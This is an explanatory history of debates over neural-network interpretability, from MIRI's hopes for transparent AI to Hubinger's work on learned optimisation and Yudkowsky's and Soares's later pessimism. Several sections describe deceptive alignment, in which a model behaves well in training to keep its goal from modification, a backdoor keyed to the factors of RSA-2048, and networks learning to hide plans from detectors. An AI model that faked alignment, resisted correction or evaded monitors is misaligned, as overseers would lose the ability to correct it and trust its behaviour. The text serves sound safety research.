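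The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes started the longest LessWrong discussion of this with *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?* (2025), which asked whether the programmers of an AGI would write facts such as "tires are usually black" into its source code. If they did, the code would be too long and complicated for anyone to understand, because almost every fact about the world has exceptions and complications. Some tires are not black, for example, and black ones stop looking black when they are muddy. If the programmers did not write the facts in, they would have to write a learning algorithm that discovered them. That algorithm might be short and clear, but what it learned could still be inscrutable, as happened with GPT-3, which a fairly simple learning algorithm produced.

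In Byrnes's argument, "transparent" can describe either how a system learns or what it has learned, and people may understand the first without understanding the second. In his 2015 exchange with Jacob Cannell, Soares had imagined a future programmer who could explain both.

MIRI was not planning to write the facts by hand, since its second theme ruled out a return to early AI. A commenter suggested a more plausible version of the hope, which was that a good learning algorithm might store each concept in a known format and use it in a known way, so that people could find the concept for tires even among a billion others. The commenter thought this was reasonable to believe before anyone knew how deep learning would develop. Arbital's "transparent prior", in which diamond might be category number 803,844, is an example of the same idea.

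### Restricting how a system is built

Another commenter defended the tweet with a rule of thumb from engineering. To make something both complicated and secure, people restrict how they build it, rather than building it in any way that works and trying to secure it afterwards. For example, a programmer who uses a well-designed formal language can often prove quite easily that a program is secure, but it is very hard to prove anything important about a downloaded program that was written with no thought of proof.

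A simple example is whether a program ever stops. A program that counts down from 100 to 0 obviously does. It is harder to tell for a program that starts from any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, it goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. In 2025, when the commenter used this example, nobody had proved the Collatz conjecture, which says that this program stops for every starting number. But in a programming language that allows only loops with a fixed number of steps, nobody can write the second program, and every program they can write will stop.

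Others thought the example exaggerated the difficulty. Mathematicians had proved partial results, and one commenter pointed out that people had checked every starting number up to 2^71. A program that starts from a 64-bit number will therefore always stop, whether or not anyone proves the general claim. Securing a finished product can work if developers need only a limited guarantee.

The rule of thumb is a good reason to try MIRI's approach, but it does not show that the approach could work. Nobody had defined a benign way of thinking as exactly as "stops" is defined, and much of the deconfusion work was meant to supply that definition. A restricted language also excludes some useful programs. If these include every program that can learn as well as GPT-3, developers have to choose between a transparent system and a capable one. One commenter thought that the old plan of proving an AI's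 goals safe had never been realistic for unaided humans, but was becoming conceivable with AI to help with the proofs.

### Whether other methods are easier to read

People who hope for a transparent alternative often have probabilistic or logical models in mind. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) that these only look readable. His example is a small causal model in which the season affects both the rain and the sprinkler, and either of these can make the pavement wet. The model seems very clear because its variables have familiar names, but the mathematics does not use those names. If someone replaces "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings, the model works exactly as before but is much harder to understand. The same structure could also describe how the season affects a person's sleep.

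In Wentworth's view, interpretability means connecting the parts of a model to things in the world, and a label does not do this. If a system has a node named "tree", someone still has to check that it responds to trees, which is the same task researchers face with an unnamed unit in a neural network. He thought it might be lucky that neural networks were prevailing over other approaches, because nobody could mistakenly believe they understood a neural network.

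Byrnes agreed with most of this but thought the title was too strong. He argued that a probabilistic model that solves a problem with 5 unlabelled numbers is easier to interpret than a neural network that needs 5,000, but that the difference between a trillion numbers and a quadrillion hardly matters because neither is readable. Muehlhauser had made much the same point about large Bayesian networks in 2013.

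Wentworth's argument also leaves out the advantage that Arbital attributed to dynamic Bayesian networks, which is that the arrows show where to look for the cause of something even without labels. A weight in an ordinary neural network has no such fixed meaning.

The LessWrong writer 1a3orn (2023), in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, went further and argued that an easier alternative probably does not exist. The only general intelligence that evolution has produced runs on huge numbers of simple connected units. Programmers spent decades building specialised systems to recognise images and translate languages, and neural networks then overtook those systems within a few years. 1a3orn considers today's networks the easiest to read of the known working ways to connect many simple units. Anyone with a copy of a neural network can read every weight, whereas the units in a brain fire at different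 times and even the strength of a connection is hard to measure.

On this view, neural networks are hard to interpret mostly because of what they have to learn. People write about nearly everything that exists and much that doesn't, so predicting their writing well requires a complicated representation of the world. 1a3orn expects that any other kind of model that predicted text as well as the best networks would also be very hard to interpret at first. It may still be possible to interpret such models. Johannes Kepler discovered the laws of planetary motion using Tycho Brahe's long tables of observations, which an astronomer in 1600 might have called inscrutable and recommended abandoning for another method.

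The history is decent evidence that hand-written systems would not have reached general intelligence. It is weaker evidence against the alternative MIRI was looking for, which would also learn from data. Evolution did not select for readable brains, and the industry selected its methods mostly for performance, so it isn't very surprising that neither produced a learner that keeps its knowledge in a readable form.

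### The argument from complexity

Cole Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), a post he described as intuitive speculation, offers a more mathematical reason to expect unreadable contents. Wyeth accepts that someone could probably write a fairly short algorithm for intelligence, but he expects it to learn and modify itself until it looks like noise.

He relies partly on a 2006 proof by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Legg showed that a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must be roughly that complex itself. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

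The proof works by constructing a sequence that defeats a given predictor. Take a predictor that begins by guessing 0 and afterwards always guesses that the last symbol will repeat. To defeat it, make every symbol the opposite of its guess. It guesses 0, so the first symbol is 1. Then it guesses 1, so the second symbol is 0. The sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0, and the predictor gets this very simple pattern wrong every time. The same trick works on any predictor that a computer can run, and the program that does it only has to contain the predictor and an instruction to reverse each guess:

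length of the defeating program = length of the predictor + a small constant

A predictor 1,000 bits long therefore fails on some sequence whose complexity is little more than 1,000 bits. To learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits, a predictor must be roughly a million bits long. Wyeth applies this to language models by distinguishing the simple training algorithm from the trained model. People care about the predictions of the trained model, which is enormously complicated.

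Legg's proof concerns the length of a predictor and does not measure how hard it is to read. It therefore does not support the conclusion one commenter on Byrnes's post drew from it, that people never had any chance of fully understanding a learned system and that better AI will only be harder to interpret. No short formula will reproduce a telephone directory, but anyone can look up a number in one because the entries are in a known order. A capable system might similarly contain far too much for one person to learn and still be organised so that people can find what they need.

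Wyeth has another argument that bears more directly on organisation. A file compressed as far as possible looks like noise, because any remaining pattern would allow further compression. If learning is a kind of compression, a system that learns extremely well may remove the regularities that would help a person read it. An alphabetical directory is far from fully compressed. Keeping a system's knowledge in such a convenient form might therefore make the system less efficient, but MIRI had already said in 2018 that its methods did not need to be as efficient as machine learning.

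Wyeth also questions how much safety a clear algorithm would provide. Developers might know exactly what they had told it to optimise, as they do with a language model that learns to predict the next word, and still face the problem of inner alignment. He thinks a deeper understanding of intelligence would probably lead to safer algorithms, mainly because people could choose the goal more wisely, but that shortness and elegance add little safety on their own. A commenter replied that a well-understood design can at least rule out particular failures. For instance, if developers set strict limits on an AI's probabilities, nobody can manipulate it by promising an enormous reward that it considers almost impossible, but a safe system also has to avoid every other serious failure.

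### Reading only the goals

People might not need to understand everything a system has learned. Another commenter on Byrnes's post suggested dividing the system, like AIXI, into a part that predicts the world and a part that holds its values. A superintelligence would know many things that humans don't, so its world model would have to be partly unreadable. This would be acceptable if people could read the values and be confident the values were right. Yudkowsky had said something similar in 2013, when he accepted an opaque vision module in a safe AI, and MIRI's second theme referred only to "parts" of cognition.

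The values, however, have to refer to things in the world model. A commenter imagined an AI that wants only paperclips and comes to believe that it lives in a simulation, whose operators will make paperclips in the real world if it takes a particular action. People could read its values perfectly and still have no idea what it would do next. Large language models do not have separate values and world models, because training mixes what they know and how they decide in the same weights. Developers who wanted readable values would have to build in that separation, and would then face the diamond problem of connecting a stated goal to concepts that the system had learned.

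## Evan Hubinger's case for interpretability at MIRI from 2019

In 2019, while Soares and Yudkowsky were still looking for a replacement for gradient descent, MIRI hired Evan Hubinger, who wanted to look inside the networks that gradient descent already produces. He thought that developers would struggle to guarantee anything about such a network's behaviour unless they could interpret it. His reasons begin with a paper that MIRI supported and announced in June of that year.

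### When a trained network has a goal of its own

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally for outputs, plans or strategies that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser, while many of the networks it finds are more like bottle caps. But it could also find a network that does its own searching, for example by predicting the results of several plans and picking the best. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta".

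They use a toy model to explain why training might produce one. Suppose that an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different response, and that training has P units of optimisation to spend. Training can spend them on tuning the responses, in which case the N situations have to share them. Or it can spend f(x) units on building a search procedure, which then contributes x units in every situation. Each situation gets

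(P − f(x)) / N + x

Let P be 100, and suppose a search procedure that adds 10 units in each situation takes 50 units to build. With 2 situations, tuning alone gives each of them 50 units, while building the search gives 50/2 + 10 = 35. With 20 situations, tuning gives each only 5 units, while the search gives 12.5. So a varied environment favours networks that search. The model doesn't address whether gradient descent can find such a network. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and a half-built search procedure may be useless.

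Nobody chooses the goal of a network like this. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training an agent to reach the door of a maze when every door in training happens to be red. An agent whose goal is to reach doors and an agent whose goal is to reach red things would score equally well in training. They would behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

Testers could catch that mistake by painting some doors blue. The mistake in a second example is harder to catch. In training, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The reward arrives with the light, so the training data contain enough information to tell that the lamp matters and the button doesn't. But an agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press the button behave identically, and training compares agents only by their behavior. Someone who could read the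 two agents' goals could choose between them.

In the worst case, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, the network knows about its training. For example, a robot might want to reach corner B of a room when training rewards it for reaching corner A. The robot will run five times, but only the first two runs are training. If it goes to B during training, the training process will change its goal to A, so it will reach B only once. If it goes to A twice, it keeps its goal and can go to B in the remaining three runs. A robot that understands this will go to A until training ends, so its training record will look the same as that of a robot that wants to reach A.

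For this to happen, the robot must have a goal that extends beyond the next change to its weights, have some idea of which behavior training rewards, and expect the threat of modification to end. Hubinger and colleagues did not think the systems of 2019 were dangerous in this way, and they called their work speculative. Yudkowsky's smile-producing AI also passed its tests with the wrong goal, but only because it was too weak to do anything else. The robot passes its tests deliberately, so its record would become more convincing if it were more intelligent.

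One remedy is to select networks partly by what goes on inside them. Hubinger and colleagues thought this desirable but not feasible, mainly because the available transparency methods were too weak. They also worried that whatever did the selecting would need to be better at finding problems than the network was at hiding them.

### What the argument owes to agent theory

The paper grew partly out of MIRI's older work. Its measure of optimisation, which counts how many times a search has halved the range of possibilities, comes from an essay Yudkowsky wrote in 2008. Yudkowsky had also discussed the paper's subject on Arbital under the name "optimization daemons", a term Hubinger and colleagues hoped to replace because it made the process sound too human. Scott Garrabrant, one of the five co-authors, also co-wrote *Embedded Agency*. Before the paper came out, MIRI listed it as "The Inner Alignment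 Problem" among its recent work on agent foundations.

The argument also lacks a general, precise definition of an optimiser, which agent theory might supply. Hubinger and colleagues said that not having one made it hard to tell whether a given network was an optimiser. Software that proves facts about networks cannot check for dangerous optimisation until someone defines it. Someone watching a chess program without knowing what a game tree is would have the same difficulty.

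But the argument needs much less theory than MIRI's agenda had called for, and relies on it mostly for vocabulary. It doesn't depend on an account of ideal reasoning, and readers can understand the examples of the red doors and the lamp without knowing Solomonoff's work.

### Olah's four hopes

In November 2019, Hubinger published *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, his account of how Olah expected the search for goals hidden inside networks to go. Olah then led Clarity, an interpretability team at OpenAI. Hubinger warned that everything in the post was his own interpretation. Olah replied in the comments that it was "a pretty accurate description" of his views, though he credited many of the ideas to a wider group of researchers around the online journal *Distill*. The post is therefore good evidence of Olah's views, but it is evidence of a MIRI researcher's views only where Hubinger speaks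 for himself.

Olah hoped interpretability would help in four ways, which Hubinger lists in Olah's order of importance. The first is auditing a system before release. Olah's team practised this with an "auditing game", a forerunner of the audits that AI developers have carried out since 2025. One researcher secretly alters a network, for example, so that it labels both cats and dogs as rifles. Another then has to work out what changed by studying the network's insides, without looking at its mistakes.

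The second is deliberate design. Researchers mostly improved networks by trial and error, and Olah wanted them to learn why a network worked and use that to build the next one. He compared the existing practice to building bridges by piling up wood, saying that people who have never seen an engineer analyse a bridge may not realise there is anything to worry about when they build a bigger one. He admitted that trial and error was hard to beat. His team had found a cluster of neurons that detect three-dimensional curves in the image classifier InceptionV1 and concluded that adding neurons there might help, but meanwhile somebody else got much better results by adding layers at random and trying a dozen other changes.

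Third, people could give a network feedback on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer itself, much as a teacher asks students to show their working. Fourth, they could use networks as microscopes. They would train a network to make predictions, study what it had learned, and act on that knowledge themselves, instead of training an agent to act in the world. For example, they could study the knowledge of languages stored inside Google Translate instead of just using its translations. Olah agreed that microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents, and he was mostly betting on the other three. In a later review of the post, the researcher Daniel Filan noted that Go players had learned a lot from the moves of strong Go programs, but as far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about the game from the programs' internals.

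All four hopes depend on the readability claim. Hubinger reports that Olah's belief in very strong interpretability set him apart from many others in AI safety. Olah imagined something like running a compiler backwards, turning a network into a program that people can read. For the four-weight network described earlier, that program would be one line that returns the absolute value of x. For a large network, it might be as long as the Linux kernel, but it would describe what the network actually does, and people could understand it.

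The researcher Wei Dai asked what it would mean for such a program to be faithful to a network, since networks work with continuous quantities. Gabriel Goh, of Olah's team, suggested that it should be able to replace the original "with no impact on final accuracy", and said the team was trying this on a fairly sophisticated vision model. Matching accuracy is a demanding standard for an image classifier, but it isn't enough to rule out deception, because a readable copy of the robot that left out its plan to go to corner B after training would still match the original on every training run.

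Olah also predicted how readability would change as networks improved. Very simple models, such as a linear formula, are easy to read. Somewhat larger ones are confusing, he thought, because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. As networks become more powerful, their concepts become clearer, and he had found InceptionV1 easier to read than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expected this to continue up to roughly human ability, beyond which concepts would stay crisp but become increasingly alien to people. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, similarly expected AI systems to become more interpretable as they get more powerful, because they will use features that humans also tend to use (Bergal, 2019, *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*).

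Hubinger was more hopeful than Olah about the last part of the curve. He thought that readability might fall there only because a human was reading alone, and that a person with AI assistance might keep up.

Filan didn't find the evidence convincing. Better image classifiers seemed to have more human concepts, but researchers did not know how the networks constructed them. Activation maximisation, the technique in Muehlhauser's note, can also produce bizarre, unrecognisable pictures. He added that the concepts a system uses can be simple but still hard to find. People understand each other's concepts easily, for example, but neuroscientists can't identify those concepts from the brain's wiring. Olah's team later explained parts of a vision network by inspecting its weights and neurons by hand, but Filan did not expect that to work for much larger systems.

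Olah accepted that his approach might fail on language, planning or very large networks. But he said that in 2013 many people had thought it impossible to really understand vision networks. Muehlhauser was not one of them, as he thought that year that the methods could improve. Olah also worried that sceptics would demand more each time researchers made progress.

### An overseer that looks inside

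Hubinger's own agenda builds on the idea of feedback on process. He developed the agenda at OpenAI, with guidance from Paul Christiano, and published it in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). The aim is a system that never behaves "unacceptably". Deceiving its operators would be unacceptable, but making an honest mistake or doing nothing useful would not.

A good record in training provides surprisingly weak evidence of this. Suppose that a system behaves acceptably at every one of m training steps and then faces n similar steps after release. For someone who began by considering every failure rate equally likely, the chance of at least one unacceptable action after release is

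n / (m + n + 1)

With a million steps of each kind, this is almost exactly one half. The formula also assumes that the system treats both kinds of step alike, which a deceptive system would not do.

In ordinary adversarial training, a second system looks for inputs that make the first one misbehave, and training then penalises the misbehaviour. Christiano had pointed out that a deceptive network could get around this by behaving well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored. The second system can't produce the factors, so it will never trigger the misbehaviour, but someone may well publish them after the network's release.

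Christiano therefore proposed relaxing the second system's task. It only has to describe a situation, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and does not have to produce one. An overseer then estimates

chance of unacceptable behaviour ≈ chance that the situation arises × chance that the network misbehaves if it does

If the overseer puts these at 1% and 50%, the estimate is 0.5%, and training penalises the network accordingly. The overseer can't get the second figure by running the network, because nobody has the input. The overseer has to look inside the network, notice that it checks for the factors, and work out what the network would do if it found them. Training can then penalise reasoning that would lead to a bad action before the network has taken one.

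The overseer in Hubinger's scheme is a strengthened version of the network, such as a person who can consult the network. If the network is already untrustworthy, the overseer may be too. Hubinger suggests taking an earlier version that people still trust, using it to check later versions and find where the fault appeared, and then retraining from just before that point.

The network might also fool the overseer, which is the problem of informed oversight from MIRI's 2016 agenda. Hubinger proposed that the overseer be doubtful by default and approve only a network transparent enough that the overseer would have noticed a fault. An opaque network would then not be approved merely because it had no visible faults. For this to work, some network must be both highly capable and transparent enough to satisfy a doubtful overseer, which he considered the most critical condition. He wrote that the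 approach has little chance of working if no method can produce such a network.

Hubinger described three ways to make a network transparent, and expected to need some combination of them. Researchers can inspect the finished network, reward it during training for being readable, or choose an architecture that is easier to read. They might combine two of these by building a network with separate parts for its world model, search and objective, and then inspecting the world model to check that it contains no goals. Choosing a more readable architecture is a modest form of transparency by design, but Hubinger wanted to apply it to networks trained by gradient descent.

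Rewarding a network for being readable is risky because, as Olah and his co-authors had warned, a network trained to look right in their tools may learn to fool them. Suppose a tool detects plans to deceive, and training penalises every plan it detects. The network can avoid the penalty by no longer making such plans or by representing them in a form the tool misses, and gradient descent will favour whichever change is easier to reach. Auditing a finished network avoids this pressure, although a deceptive network may still pass.

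### The sceptics of 2019

Wei Dai had started an argument about interpretability a few weeks before the post on Olah appeared. In *AI Alignment Open Thread October 2019* (2019), he complained of "a wave of optimism" about it among safety researchers. He believed they had not thought it through, and said he wasn't getting good answers to his questions.

Shah replied that the usefulness of interpretability depends on how one expects AI to progress and what one demands from safety work. Interpretability is unlikely to be enough if AI becomes powerful in a sudden jump, or if people want a proof that a system is safe. If progress is gradual, ordinary engineering practice should work, and tools for looking inside a system are an obvious part of it. Weaker systems will go wrong first, and engineers can find out why and correct the next ones. Shah added that this approach assumes the first failure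 isn't fatal, because engineering makes things highly reliable but not perfect.

Soares had said in 2017 that he didn't expect a proof of safety, so that half of Shah's test gave him no reason to reject interpretability. The other half was a bigger obstacle for anyone who shared Yudkowsky's fear of an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave. Hubinger's agenda does not fit neatly into Shah's test, since it aims to detect such a system before it fails. Shah suspected that Olah and Hubinger would not defend interpretability on his grounds.

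Wei Dai supported the research, although he wasn't very optimistic about it or any other approach, because he thought people should try many things that each had a low chance of success. He accepted the effort claim but doubted the readability claim. He also thought interpretability was more likely to help people notice a misaligned system than to help them align one. He thought it would be impractically expensive to have people study reverse-compiled networks and comment on their reasoning during training, and he feared that competition would push developers to release systems without it.

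Another participant, Matthew Barnett, first argued that mistakes in reading a network would mostly be harmless. He compared this to engineers, who design bridges without quantum mechanics and don't worry that a bridge will exploit the small difference between their model and reality. After more thought, he agreed that a network sometimes might exploit such a difference, and noted that Olah and Hubinger also accepted that simple uses of transparency tools can fail against deception.

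In the comments on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Ben Pace of LessWrong raised an objection close to MIRI's reasons for wanting transparency by design. He thought turning a network into readable code would be incredibly useful, but pointed out that a codebase somebody else wrote without security in mind is typically very hard to secure, even when every line is readable.

### How far Hubinger spoke for MIRI

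Hubinger already believed in interpretability when he joined MIRI. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, he wrote that the move did not reflect any substantive change in his beliefs, and that he chose MIRI because it was the easiest and most convenient place to continue his research. He named relaxed adversarial training as a fairly up-to-date statement of what he thought needed to be done. MIRI exempted his work from its policy of keeping research private by default. In the Future of Life Institute's 2020 podcast *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals*, he said his theoretical research was similar to what he had done at OpenAI.

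In its December fundraising post, MIRI (2019) said that producing the paper on learned optimisation had significantly clarified its thinking. Garrabrant rated the paper as comparable in importance to *Embedded Agency* as an explanation of why alignment is hard, and he and others at MIRI found Hubinger's continuing research "quite exciting". But MIRI added that individual projects did not necessarily represent other researchers' views, and it still recommended the 2018 update as an overview of its strategy. The post shows that MIRI's researchers accepted the problem and thought Hubinger's attempt worth supporting, but not that Soares or Yudkowsky expected people to succeed in reading networks.

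There is some evidence that MIRI's researchers did not share Hubinger's optimism about interpretability. Bergal (2019), in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, lists disagreements that Christiano saw between himself and them, including that he was relatively optimistic about verification and interpretability as ways to achieve inner alignment, and they were not. This is Christiano's account of people he disagreed with, and it names nobody at MIRI, but it dates from September 2019, shortly before Hubinger joined. On this question, Hubinger was closer to Christiano than to MIRI.

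Hubinger's published work at MIRI also shows this difference. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares ways of making AI safe "under the current machine learning paradigm". The first proposal combines reinforcement learning with transparency tools, and others use relaxed adversarial training. The paper appeared under MIRI's name in May 2020, when MIRI was still mainly trying to build something other than current machine learning.

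## Yudkowsky and Soares on interpretability since 2021

By September 2021, MIRI had given up its main attempt to replace gradient descent, and Yudkowsky had no other plan. That month, he took questions from invited researchers in an online chat. One asked how he would redirect everybody's work if he were in charge, and he said the first reply that came to mind was "I don't know" (*Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, 2021).

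Yudkowsky was surprised that deep learning systems began to generalise with such simple designs and improved so quickly with more computing power. He had once thought a system would have to rewrite itself before it could rise past human level, but he could now imagine one doing so without that step. If that happened, the first dangerous AI might well be a large trained network that nobody could interpret.

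### The remarks on Chris Olah

When a participant asked about the growth of AI safety as a field, Yudkowsky said he felt "very grim" about it. He thought nearly everybody was avoiding the hard problems, partly because researchers prefer projects they know will succeed and produce a publishable paper. He made an exception for Christiano, who was at least trying to have foundational ideas, though Yudkowsky considered them all wrong. He also credited some past and present MIRI researchers, such as Taylor, with useful notions.

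Yudkowsky also called Olah "exceptional in the field" for working on a path to something important, but predicted that he would get "far too little done far too late". He expected that when developers faced an AGI that they could not align and people needed to know whether it was plotting to kill them, transparency researchers would have only an interesting picture of what the model attends to in its 47th layer.

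Yudkowsky praised the direction of Olah's research but doubted its speed. He gave no reason to think that networks are unreadable in principle, and he probably would not have called the path important if he had thought it could not succeed. Still, he was comparing Olah with a field whose work he considered mostly "fake or pointless or predictable", so the praise shows more about his opinion of that field than about his hopes for interpretability.

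One participant hoped people could check a powerful system piece by piece, with AI assistants helping them follow its reasoning. Yudkowsky had not seen a plausible account of how checking individual thoughts would let people trust results they couldn't check themselves. If an AI designed microscopic machines, people could look at the AI's code and numbers and still not know whether the machines were safe to build. He also expected an untrustworthy superintelligence to fool anyone who read its explanations, so people would need some reason to trust it before reading them.

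### What a proof would leave out

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist and participant in the discussion, was more hopeful because he saw mathematical proof as the most powerful tool for constraining AI. The Metamath project had formalised roughly the mathematics in an undergraduate degree, and a 500-line program could rapidly check all 38,000 of its theorems. An early AI prover, GPT-f, could already prove 56% of them. Omohundro wanted developers to prove that an AI system would stay within safe limits, and he wanted hardware that would not run software without such a proof.

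Yudkowsky asked what the theorem would say. Interval arithmetic, which Soares had used in 2018 to illustrate one kind of theory, can put limits on the rounding errors in a network's calculations. But the lethal danger did not come from rounding errors, and Yudkowsky saw no way to get from such limits to a conclusion about what a mind is trying to do in the outside world.

Omohundro answered with the example of a robot butler that must not leave the premises. He thought engineers could formally describe the robot's location and the property's boundaries, much as they already do, but more carefully. Suppose they prove that the butler always stops when its computed position reaches the garden wall. If its wheels slip and it travels 3 metres further than it computes, it will end up in the street even though the theorem is true. Engineers can measure how much wheels slip and leave a margin, but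 nobody knows how to do the same for a requirement such as "is not trying to harm anyone".

Omohundro then recommended probabilistic circuits, models he considered easier to interpret and prove things about. Yudkowsky replied that Omohundro was "preaching to the choir", but that the problem would still be far from solved. If a machine inferred such a model from data, the model would come without comments and would not exactly match either human concepts or reality. There would still be "a great type-gap" between what people could prove and what they wanted to be true. He said the gap might be bridgeable, but that people could not just assume it away.

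This limits what Yudkowsky could have hoped for from transparency by design. He clearly preferred readable representations to "giant inscrutable vectors", but he did not think they would make an AI safe. He implied the same in 2013, when he asked Karnofsky how a machine as transparent as Karnofsky liked could still go wrong.

### The argument of *AGI Ruin*

In 2022, Yudkowsky set out his pessimism at length in *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. He would accept an AI that could carry out some decisive task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and does not ask for a proof of safety.

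He also denies that alignment is impossible. He thinks people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, because the methods that work may be simple. His example is max(x, 0), the rule that the units in the four-weight network follow. For decades, most researchers used a more complicated function that worked far worse. He thinks AGI is so dangerous because people have to find the right methods before they run the first system that could kill everyone.

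Yudkowsky's argument about interpretability starts from the state of the tools. He writes that people have no idea what is going on inside a large network, and that graphs of a layer's attention don't help them tell whether the system was planning to kill them. "No idea" was too strong even in 2022, since Olah's team had already explained parts of a vision network, but he was right that no tool could detect such a plan. However, detecting one might not require fully understanding the network, since people might find a murderous plan without learning how the network translates French. His point also describes the tools of the time and gives no reason to expect later ones to fail.

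He then supposes that the tools work while the system is still too weak to kill anyone. Knowing that a system of medium strength is planning to kill people does not by itself allow them to build a stronger system that isn't. This is true, but developers could discard the first system and train another, as Olah had hoped. Whether that would help depends on how often training produces a safe system. Suppose that safe systems always pass the inspection and that 1% of unsafe ones slip through. If s is the share of trained systems that are safe, then

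share of passing systems that are safe = s / (s + 0.01 × (1 − s))

If one system in ten is safe, a system that passes has a 92% chance of being safe. If one in a thousand is safe, the chance is only 9%, and developers would have to train about 91 systems on average to get one that passed. Yudkowsky thinks training produces more or less accidental goals, so he would expect the second case or worse. Someone who thinks training usually comes close to the intended goal could be much more confident in a system that passes the same detector. The formula also leaves out the possibility that developers might learn from each failure where the bad plan came from and change the training accordingly.

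Even a perfect detector would not stop other developers. In Yudkowsky's example, DeepMind refuses to run its system and Facebook's AI laboratory destroys the world two years later, so the discovery only lets people die "with more dignity". The phrase is less dismissive than it sounds, because in the 2021 chat he had used almost the same words for the best strategy he could think of, which was to put humanity in a better position to benefit from an unexpected breakthrough.

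Clear evidence of such a plan might, however, persuade other developers, or their governments, to stop as well. In his 2025 essay, Amodei makes the related argument that people disagree so much about the risk of deceptive AI partly because nobody can look inside a model and catch it thinking deceitful thoughts. Yudkowsky had already argued in 2022 that an agreement among all the powerful developers to stop would only delay the disaster unless both hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide.

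Developers might also use a detector during training and penalise whatever it flags. Yudkowsky shares Hubinger and Olah's worry that this would partly produce unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. The four-weight network shows how that can happen. Suppose a detector raises an alarm whenever the upper unit's result is above 5. An input of 3 sets it off, because the unit multiplies 3 by 2 and gets 6. Training that penalises alarms can change that weight from 2 to 1 and the weight that follows it from 0.5 to 1. The unit then gives 3 and the detector raises no alarm, but the network's output is still 3.

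Saving the detector for a final check does not entirely avoid this problem. If developers train 91 systems and release the first one that passes, they are also selecting for systems that fool the detector. The argument does not show how much concealment a given amount of training produces, but researchers have since begun to measure this.

Yudkowsky also says that the contents of a network may be "utterly alien". He thought GPT-3's thoughts would very probably not translate well into human ones, even if people could see past the numbers. He offers little evidence for this. Olah expected alien concepts only in systems beyond human ability, though those are the systems that worry Yudkowsky.

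Other points in the list suggest that people might read a plan correctly and still not see what it would do. Yudkowsky imagines showing people in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and not understand why the air comes out cold, because they don't know the physics it relies on. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to approve a superintelligence's plans one at a time. It is less of a problem for someone who wants to know the system's goals, since people can recognise an intention to kill them without understanding the method.

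### Soares's support and his warning

Soares was pessimistic for similar reasons. In July 2022, in "On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge", he complained that most other researchers' plans did not address what he saw as the central difficulty, which is that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour. Yudkowsky makes the same claim in *AGI Ruin*. If they are right, reassuring findings from inside a weak system may be little evidence about a stronger one.

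Soares nevertheless still supported interpretability research. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he called it some of the best research that many people can pursue in small steps, but warned that understanding AI systems better may help people make them more powerful. He wanted researchers who came across such insights to keep them private, or to share them only within a network of people who had promised not to use them to advance AI.

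He did not want interpretability research to become secret immediately, because he guessed that the field was not yet near any insight that would make AI much more capable, and he thought secrecy would slow its growth. He also said that anyone who wanted AI research to be less open should start with work that directly makes AI more powerful. But if interpretability ever succeeded enough to matter, he expected it to produce serious improvements in capability "before it saves us".

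In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Soares expects that if people could see in detail how a language model works, they would find a mess of coincidences and improvised tricks, much as programmers do when they read old code. Such a system is probably inefficient and sometimes works against itself, so whoever untangles it to control its goals will also make it think faster and more accurately. Soares suspects that the inefficiencies are easier to spot than the misdirected goals, so the first big gains in capability would come before the first big gains in alignment.

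Supporting the research is consistent with fearing this result. Soares thinks that people cannot align AI without understanding it, and that the understanding will be useful to everyone, including people who do not care about alignment. In 2018, MIRI gave a similar reason for keeping its own theory private.

The weakest part of the argument is the order of events. One commenter on the 2023 warning knew of only two papers in which interpretability had improved language models, both from the same laboratory. The commenter thought that most progress came from scale and from trial and error, but added that experiments become more expensive as models grow, so developers may start to look for ideas in interpretability. A commenter on *AI as a science* argued that making a network behave well in new situations requires understanding certain large-scale properties, whereas rewriting it as an efficient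 machine requires knowing its algorithms in fine detail. This is a good objection to the claim that alignment research in general speeds up AI, but it applies less well to mechanistic interpretability, which aims at the fine detail.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Another commenter on the warning pointed out that interpretability depends on tools as well as insights, and that tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them. The commenter would accept AI progress arriving six months sooner if everyone who built a model could easily look inside it and did. Soares would presumably ask whether those people would know what to do about what they found.

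He had also come to see a new role for reading networks. In 2015 he had mostly discussed theory as work that people would do in advance. In 2023 he described interpretability researchers as laying "an important foundation stone" for a possible future science of artificial minds. That science would be mature when people could write small programs by hand that do things only trained networks can do now, and could predict a system's strange failures before seeing them. This resembles the hope that trained networks might supply the observations for a theory, as Faraday's notes did for Maxwell.

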